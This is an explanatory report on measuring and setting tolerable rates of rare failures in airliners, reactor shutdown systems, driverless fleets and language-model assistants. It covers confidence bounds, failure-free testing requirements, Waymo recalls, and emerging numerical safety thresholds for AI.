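# Estimating and controlling rare failures in autonomous systems used at large scale

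## Why rare failures matter at large scale

Aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems, driverless cars and language models may fail so rarely that no practical test would reveal the failure, yet run for so many hours, or answer so many requests, that it happens regularly in service. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) listed requirements of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours for civil airliners and less than one failure per trillion hours for a processor in urban trains. They argued that nobody knew how to demonstrate that complex software met such figures. Language models have brought the same problem into consumer products. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that a typical pre-release evaluation uses thousands of examples, while a released model may process billions of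 queries a day.

### Counting failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, either because the system broke its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second case matters for language models because nobody can write a complete specification of a good answer. A fault is the underlying cause of a failure, such as a mistake in the code, and it can exist for years without causing one.

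A failure rate also depends on where someone draws the line between success and failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. Raising the limit to 20 seconds would lower the failure rate without any change to the valve.

The failure rate is how often a defined failure occurs per unit of use. Exposure is the total amount of use, which engineers count in requests, miles or hours. A demand is an occasion when a system has to do its job. The best unit depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a rate per hour suits equipment that continuously controls a dangerous process, while a probability of failure on demand suits a reactor's emergency shutdown, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For flight controls, they suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible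 than a rate per hour, because the danger peaks at take-off and landing.

Let p be the probability that one demand ends in failure, and n the number of demands. Each demand adds p to the expected number of failures, so the total is np. If the demands are independent, meaning that knowing how one turned out does not change the odds for any other, their probabilities of passing multiply. All n then pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very nearly 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on the product np. The chance is about 1% when np is 0.01, 63% when it is 1, and above 99% when it is 5.

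Suppose a hypothetical AI assistant answers a billion requests a day, and one response in a million fails in a defined way, such as by giving usable instructions for making a poison. The assistant then fails about 1,000 times a day, or once every 86 seconds on average. A developer who tests it on 10,000 prompts drawn from the same traffic has only about a 1% chance of seeing even one failure. A billion requests a day is also a modest figure, since ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

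The second system is a fleet of 10,000 driverless vehicles that each cover 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 500 million miles. Suppose a serious failure occurs once per 100 million miles, counting each mile as one demand. A single vehicle would then have one serious failure every 2,000 years on average, while the fleet would have about five a year.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is not far from this size. It adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, with reported plans for 8,000 by the end of 2026. At the current fleet size, that is about 50,000 miles per car per year. Waymo (2026) counted just over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in its five main service areas.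 The imaginary fleet would cover nearly twice that in a single year.

| Case | Failure rate | Exposure | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, pre-release test | 1 per million requests | 10,000 requests | 0.01 | 1% |
| Assistant, one day of service | 1 per million requests | 1 billion requests | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| Fleet, road test | 1 per 100 million miles | 1 million miles | 0.01 | 1% |
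| Fleet, one year of service | 1 per 100 million miles | 500 million miles | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 airliners over 30 years | 1 per billion hours | about 100 million hours | 0.1 | about 10% |

The last row is Littlewood and Strigini's example of why a requirement of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable, even though it looks strange. At that rate, a whole fleet still has about a one in ten chance of a catastrophe from that one system over its working life, and an airliner has many such systems.

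### Which input arrives, and what comes out

The number p combines two kinds of chance. The first is which input the system receives. In real use, some situations are common and others very rare, and engineers call this mix the operational profile. The second is which output the system produces for that input. A language model normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time.

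If input x makes up a share q(x) of traffic and the system fails on x with probability e(x), the overall failure rate is the sum of q(x) × e(x) over all inputs. For a language model, e(x) is the elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled response to prompt x produces a given unwanted output. In some cases, Anthropic estimated this probability by sampling many responses to each prompt and counting the harmful ones.

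Two assistants with the same p can differ in how easily testing reveals their failures. Suppose every prompt to the first has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, while the second always fails on one prompt in a million and never fails on the rest. Both fail 1,000 times a day. If the developer runs each of the 10,000 test prompts 100 times, the first assistant has a million independent chances to fail, and the probability of seeing a failure rises from 1% to 63%. For the second assistant, the probability stays at 1% because repeating a prompt never changes whether it fails.

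Real models fall between these extremes. Elicitation probabilities vary across their prompts, and most are close to zero. Much of the danger can come from the tail of the distribution, the few prompts with unusually high probabilities. People can also search for these prompts deliberately. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safety training, that looks entirely ineffective after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in deployment.

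For a vehicle, the inputs are road scenes, and the operational profile changes with the city, the season and the type of road. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that in 1993 nobody could use a figure measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. A fleet that starts driving on freeways has a new failure rate even if its software is unchanged.

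### Random and systematic failures

Reliability engineers divide failures by cause. The international standard IEC 61508, as quoted by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. For example, a bearing wears through or a capacitor fails. Two pumps from the same factory wear at different rates, so a second pump protects against the loss of the first.

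A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, manufacture, training or procedures. Electropedia, an international vocabulary, defines it in *systematic failure* (2014) as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and adds that only a change to the design, the process or some other relevant factor can eliminate it. Replacing the unit with an identical one leaves the cause in place. Software failures are systematic because software does not wear out.

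Systematic failures can still look random from the outside. Lundteigen and Rausand describe how a fault stays undiscovered until a triggering condition occurs, after which the system fails every time that condition recurs, until someone corrects the fault. If the trigger occurs at random, so do the failures, which is why it makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software. Language models differ slightly, because a recurring prompt brings the same probability of failure rather than certain failure. The fault is still systematic, since every copy of the model has it.

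Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once per 5,000 years of running. The owner of one machine could safely ignore such a fault, but an operator running 10,000 copies around the clock would see each such fault cause an error about twice a year.

### Why identical copies fail together

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected what might be impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that 100% of them had the defect, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. That inference would be absurd for a worn bearing, but it is right for a systematic fault because one event is evidence about every copy of the system.

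Shared faults also cause failures to cluster, since many copies can encounter the same trigger on the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a fault that let Waymo cars drive at speed into freeway construction zones. One car did so in Phoenix on April 11, and five did on April 19. On May 18, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. These 13 events occurred over 38 days, an average of about one every three days. If the cars had failed independently at that rate, a day with seven or more events would occur about once in 12 million days. The filing also refers to undated events, so the true average was probably higher. But even at an average of one event a day, independent failures would produce a day like May 18 only about once in 33 years.

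If a system is used n times and fails with probability p each time, the expected number of failures is np, whether or not the failures are related. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n only if the failures are independent. An assistant that averages 1,000 failures a day might produce close to 1,000 every day, or almost none for a month and then 30,000 in an afternoon, when a new software version is released or a bad prompt spreads on social media. The long-run average is the same, but a test during the quiet month would find nothing.

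A repair can reach every copy of a system at once, but it may not work. On the day of the flood event, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, and its June software remedy for construction zones reached all the affected vehicles within two weeks. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from a later recall notice that at least eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software again on November 6, and a few days later three more cars entered coned-off lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, notes that the company has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that a fix can miss part of the fault or introduce a new one. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for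 a long time without seeing a failure arise from the fix.

### What a confidence bound means

A developer cannot observe the true failure rate p, only a test result that depends partly on luck. If 10,000 prompts produce two failures, the natural estimate of p is 2 in 10,000, but a system with a higher failure rate could also have produced only two. At a true rate of 4 in 10,000, about 24% of tests of this size would show two failures or fewer. At 6.3 in 10,000, only 5% would. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore 6.3 in 10,000, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at that confidence level. For an assistant that handles a billion requests a day, the estimate implies 200,000 failures a day and the upper bound implies 630,000. Even if the test showed no failures, the bound would still be about 3 in 10,000.

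The 95% means that if developers repeated such tests many times and computed the bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true failure rate. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound. Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian methods, which do give that kind of probability but require developers to state beforehand what they believe about the system.

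An upper bound on the failure rate accounts only for random sampling error. It can be far too low if the test prompts differ from real traffic, if failures cluster, or if the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) misses some failures.

### Severity has a tail too

So far, this report has counted every failure equally, but severity can matter more than frequency. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind its November recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The same mistake with a road crew in the lane could injure someone, yet it would add the same amount to the failure count.

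Suppose that 999 of the assistant's 1,000 daily failures do $10 of damage each and the last one does $1 million. That one failure accounts for 99% of the day's harm. A tester who collected 50 random failures would have a 95% chance of finding no $1 million failures, and in that case would estimate the average damage at $10 when it is about $1,010.

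## Setting a tolerable failure rate

Setting a tolerable failure rate starts with sorting failures by severity, because a single limit on all of the assistant's failures would treat the $10 mistake and the $1 million mistake alike. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large airplanes, sorts failure conditions this way. A failure condition is a state of the airplane, such as the loss of all braking, that one or more failures cause. Each severity class has a probability limit, stated both in words and as a number.

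| Class | Typical effect | Limit in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable: may happen to every airplane of the type | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote: may happen several times across a number of airplanes | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
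| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of all airplanes of the type | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all airplanes of the type | About 1 in a billion or less |

The terms are legally binding as defined in 14 C.F.R. § 25.4, but the numbers are only guidance. Reclassifying a condition from hazardous to catastrophic makes its limit 100 times stricter. The developer of an AI assistant would need a similar list, with one tolerable rate for giving wrong opening hours and a far lower one for giving usable instructions for making a poison.

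### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA tells the history, British regulators began with a severe accident rate of about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems caused 10% of those accidents, which left an allowance of one per 10 million hours for all such hazards together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

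1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The first of the three inputs takes the accident rate of the day as the starting point for what is acceptable, the second is a rough estimate, and the third is a convenient assumption. An airplane with 500 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have five times the intended total. An equal split also ignores that some conditions are much cheaper to prevent than others. The FAA has kept the Concorde values mainly because airplanes designed under them, together with the rest of its guidance, have proved acceptably safe in service. It says the values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

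A second derivation gives the same figure without counting failure conditions. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* cites a draft from the 2000s in which a committee of regulators and manufacturers described the original purpose of the limit as ensuring that any given system has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. Dividing 1% by 10 million gives one in a billion per flight hour.

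The choice of unit can decide whether a design passes. MathPages gives the example of a system that is dangerous only in the first 30 minutes of a flight, when its failure rate is 20 per billion hours. That makes 10 failures per billion flights, however long the flights are. On 10-hour flights the average is one failure per billion hours, which just meets the limit. The average exceeds the limit on 2-hour flights, at five per billion hours, because the airplane takes off five times as often in the same number of hours.

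The one-in-a-billion limit is also only part of the safety requirement. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and no such failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA accepts a calculated result up to about three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, but it does not accept a calculation alone as proof if experience shows that the condition can occur. These calculations mostly exclude software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that the aviation software standard DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software, however carefully it was developed.

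### Industrial and nuclear systems

IEC 61508, the source of the earlier definition of random hardware failures, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a range of tolerable failure rates for a safety function, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the ranges.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
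|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

Aviation's limit is at the strict end of SIL 4. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the target for the computer-based system that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was one failure per 1,000 demands. That target is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and it looks a million times laxer than aviation's.

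The two numbers have different units, however. Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the frequency of demands makes them comparable. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, a shutdown system that failed once per 1,000 demands would fail when needed about once in 1,000 years, or once in 9 million hours. That is about 100 times more often than the aviation limit allows, rather than a million times. The two columns of the SIL table are also roughly equivalent at one demand a year, because they differ by a factor of 10,000 and a year has 8,760 hours.

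A per-demand figure can be badly misleading for a language model's safety filter. If the filter faces 100,000 dangerous requests a day, even one failure per 100,000 demands, the strictest figure in the per-demand column, would let one through every day on average.

The acceptable level of risk cannot be calculated. Littlewood treats it as a decision for society, usually made by regulators, who weigh a system's benefits against its drawbacks.

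### Human drivers as the benchmark

Driverless vehicles, unlike reactors, do a job that people already do, so their safety can be compared with that of human drivers. US roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published on November 10. At that rate, the imaginary fleet that drives 500 million miles a year would have 5.1 deaths a year.

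A full year is a better basis for a yearly budget, since the 2025 rate was 1.05 in the first half but 1.10 over the whole year. The full-year rate, from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), gives the fleet a budget of 5.5 deaths. Estimates also vary by source. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12, about 10% above NHTSA's estimate.

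The budget is a long-run average, not a ceiling for each year. If fatal crashes were independent and killed one person each, a fleet exactly on budget would still have nine or more deaths in about one year in ten.

All these figures describe the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, distracted or exhausted. If, for illustration, such people drive 10% of all miles and cause six times as many deaths per mile as careful drivers do, the average rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 times the careful rate. Careful drivers would then cause 0.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and holding the fleet to that rate would reduce its budget from 5.5 to 3.7. If the risky drivers were 11 times as dangerous as careful ones, the budget would fall to 2.75.

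Regulators increasingly use a careful human driver as the safety standard for automated vehicles. UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN's new rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation from the same month, proposes a standard equivalent to "careful and competent" human drivers. British law reformers had earlier proposed two alternatives: a vehicle as safe as a human who never causes an accident through their own fault, or one safer overall than the average driver. Some respondents consider the careful-driver standard too low for machines that never get tired. The government replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that asking for one would delay vehicles that could already save lives.

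The careful driver is hard to use as a numerical benchmark because no national statistic gives that person's death rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft UN rules contain no single bright-line performance metric. Proposed guidance summarized in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the careful-driver standard and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with different numbers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. That definition may help an inspector judge a vehicle's behavior, but it does not produce a rate per mile.

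The UK government considered a numerical target but left it out of its draft. British deployments are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics also become available after the decision to let a vehicle onto the road. The draft instead lists behaviors that examiners can test beforehand, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of data, but it assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver in tests will also crash as rarely as one. A rare systematic failure could make that assumption false.

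The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests in a footnote an indicative criterion of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation for fully automated vehicles, based on EU accident data. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the risk is no higher than in comparable manually driven services. At an average speed of 30 mph, the suggested criterion equals 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles.

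| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Yearly budget for 500 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, 2025 | 1.10 | 5.5 |
| Average US driver, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| Hypothetical careful US driver | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| EU indicative figure, at 30 mph | 0.33 | 1.7 |

A fleet with three deaths a year could be well under or well over its budget, depending on the benchmark. Each benchmark also needs adjusting for where the fleet drives, because a national average combines city streets and rural highways.

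### Limits per use and limits on the total

A fixed rate allows more accidents as use grows. If the fleet expanded from 10,000 vehicles to 100,000, the average-driver budget would rise from 5.5 deaths a year to 55. Aviation has the same problem. For the 1,000 airliners in the earlier example, a condition at the one-in-a-billion limit had about a 10% chance of ever occurring. With 10,000 airliners, the expected number of occurrences is one, so the condition no longer fits the legal wording "not anticipated to occur". The risks from separate conditions also add up. If all 100 conditions in the Concorde derivation were exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be ten even with 1,000 airliners.

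One argument for limiting the rate anyway is that a passenger's risk on a trip does not depend on how many other vehicles the company owns. A cap on the total could also do harm by stopping a safer system from replacing a more dangerous one. At the hypothetical careful-driver rate, the enlarged fleet would have 37 deaths a year, while average human drivers would have 55 over the same distance. If a regulator capped the fleet at its old size to hold down its death count, human drivers would cover the remaining distance and more people would die.

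This argument assumes that the new system replaces something more dangerous. It is weaker if the new vehicles take people off trains or create trips that nobody would otherwise have made, and weaker still for an AI assistant, since most of its requests replace nothing more dangerous. The victims may also be people who never used the product and gained nothing from its popularity. In such cases it makes more sense to set a tolerable total, T, and divide it by the number of uses, N, to get a limit of T/N per use.

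If the assistant handles a billion requests a day and may give at most one dangerous response a day, the limit is one in a billion requests. For a catastrophe that society would tolerate at most once a century, the limit would be about one in 36.5 trillion. Each doubling of traffic would halve the permitted rate. Unlike a limit on the rate, a limit on the total also requires deciding how competing companies should share it.

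Governments can set both kinds of limit. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and should make roads safer overall. Separately, the government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65% by 2035, however much people drive.

### Numerical limits for AI models

By late 2026 there was little sign that any AI developer or regulator had adopted a limit of this kind for catastrophic behavior by language models, although a company could have an unpublished one. The leading developers do have safety frameworks that state when they will add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes frameworks built around capability thresholds, in which a developer tests whether a model is approaching a dangerous ability and commits to stronger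 protections if it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes these in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) from risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of an outcome. A capability threshold concerns what a model could help someone do, without specifying how often that may happen.

Some frameworks contain parts of a numerical limit. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. xAI went further by defining catastrophic misuse in terms of expected deaths and economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). It also set quantitative thresholds for biological and chemical risks, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A definition based on deaths and damage specifies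 severity, but a tolerable rate also needs a frequency and a unit of exposure.

Outside reviewers have pressed AI developers for more specific safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with results from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still found that the major developers' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", and urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

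A numerical limit would let a developer calculate how reliable its safeguards must be. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe per 1,000 years, 100 capable people a year seek a model's help to cause one, and those who get help succeed 1% of the time. Without safeguards, we would expect one catastrophe a year, so the safeguards may fail for no more than one in 1,000 of these people. A numerical limit also has an advantage over a promise to keep risk "acceptable", because others can challenge each input to the calculation.

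One argument against setting a tolerable failure rate for AI is that developers have no history of catastrophes comparable to the accident record British regulators started from, and no agreed list of ways to cause a catastrophe. Attackers also adapt, so a failure rate measured this month may be wrong the next. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may also underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

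Aviation engineers can use the one-in-a-billion limit without observing a billion hours of flight, because they can combine the measured failure rates of separate parts and check whether those parts fail independently. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so its developer would find it much harder to show that the finished system meets a numerical limit. The developer could still use a limit to decide how much protection to build.

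## Working out what failure-free testing proves

The most direct way to show that a system meets a numerical limit is to run it many times and count the failures. Even a clean test, one with no failures, leaves some room for failure, which is why 10,000 prompts without a failure gave an upper confidence bound of about 3 in 10,000. That bound is the failure rate p at which n independent trials would all pass only 5% of the time:

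(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The upper confidence bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the failure rate is at most p, a developer needs about 3/p trials without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6/p for 99%.

A test with a failure can still support the same claim about the failure rate, but it needs more trials. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of at most one failure in n trials is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. The chance of at most two failures falls to 5% when np is 6.30.

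| Target failure rate | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures | No failures, if each trial is an hour on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 340 years |
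| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million | 630 million | 34,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 340,000 years |

Good systems often fail such tests. A system that exactly meets its target has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3/p trials. A system with half the target failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance. The developer should also fix the length of the test beforehand. If the developer plans 3/p trials but extends the test to 4.74/p after seeing one failure, a system at the target rate has two ways to pass, and its total chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

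The same arithmetic explains Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the part of the industrial safety standard that covers software's operating history. As Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, the annex requires 300,000 failure-free demands at SIL 4, or 3 billion failure-free hours for continuous operation, both at 95% confidence. Those figures are 3/p at the strict end of each SIL 4 range. The entry of 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence must be a misprint, because the entry for 95% is 3 million. The formula gives 4.6 million. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the loose end of each range, so its figures are a tenth as large, such as 300 million hours at SIL 4. They are enough to show that a system belongs in the range, while the annex's figures would show that it meets the range's strict end.

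### Testing times for life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the low failure rates that such software needs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or one failure per 10 billion hours. With a single copy running, the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear. Testing ten copies, about the most they thought budgets usually allowed, would shorten the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would shorten it to 114 years. In each case, demonstrating this failure rate with 95% confidence would require three times as long without a failure.

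Developers normally fix each fault as it appears during testing, and they can use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement and estimate the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers removed the first bug, and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. On the fitted trend, each removal cut the failure rate by about three-quarters.

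To meet the target while processing ten inputs a second, that program could fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. The trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued perfectly.

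Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. The rest take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less.

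Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs, because a tester may be able to run inputs much faster than they arrive in service. If a system with the same target receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure is expected after 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real-time systems would qualify, and noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

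Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more hopeful about small embedded programs. An automated system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, and spent most of that time checking answers. At that speed, 32 cores would need less than eight minutes to run the 4.6 million failure-free tests that support a rate of at most one failure per million at 99% confidence. In under four hours, they could also try all 134 million possible inputs of a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off switches. Exhaustive testing can establish more than any statistical bound, but only if the program's answer depends only on those inputs. For software whose failure rate must be stated per hour, supporting a rate of at most one failure per million hours with the same confidence would take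 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considered barely plausible.

### How far a driverless fleet would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same statistics to driverless cars. It calculates how many miles a developer would need to support each of three claims at 95% confidence, using human drivers' records for 2013 as the benchmark.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
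|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% reduction in deaths would require 215 billion. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

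*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 cars could cover the shorter distance in only six weeks. But a company would probably have to put its cars into public service to run a fleet of that size, so it would have to make that decision before it had the evidence. The imaginary fleet that drives 500 million miles a year would cover 275 million miles in under seven months, but would take 22 years to cover 11 billion. Testing injury and crash rates takes far fewer miles, so they are attractive substitutes for death rates if the rates rise and fall together.

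### Starting from a prior belief

These figures don't account for anything the developer knew before the test. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

Prior knowledge has to be very strong to make much difference to the conclusions drawn from failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees t hours without a failure should give the system a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. For a 90% chance of surviving a mission, the failure-free test would have to be nine times as long as the mission. An assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

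A good development record does not easily justify such a belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n earlier projects, the same approach gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. Ten successes out of ten would give 92%, assuming the new project resembles the old ones.

Choosing the prior is also difficult, because few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. A mathematically convenient distribution may contain optimistic assumptions that nobody intended. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the developers have met their goal", and then use the worst prior consistent with them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped develop this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*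 (2011), starting from the premise that safety claims are rarely certain.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to RAND's 275-million-mile problem. In their example, a developer is 90% confident before road testing that its cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The developer wants to become 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

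The worst prior puts the 90% on the highest death rate that meets the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the cars are safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. If h is the human rate and g the goal, driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^(n(h − g)). The required distance follows from

9 × e^(n(h − g)) = 19

so n = ln(19/9) ÷ (h − g), which is 0.747 divided by 1.08 per 100 million miles, or 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues also give the result for a developer who starts with 10% confidence, and the other rows below follow from the same formula.

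| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 1% | 699 million |

With a starting confidence of 50%, the required testing is almost the same as RAND's figure. At 95%, the developer already has the confidence that testing was meant to provide, so no test is necessary. The result is only as trustworthy as the starting confidence, and two honest assessors could disagree about that by more than any practical test would resolve. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on the verification of simple safety monitors that do not use machine learning, and on how often similar systems have been free of dangerous faults. This starting confidence cannot support a claim stricter than the original goal, however far the cars drive without a death.

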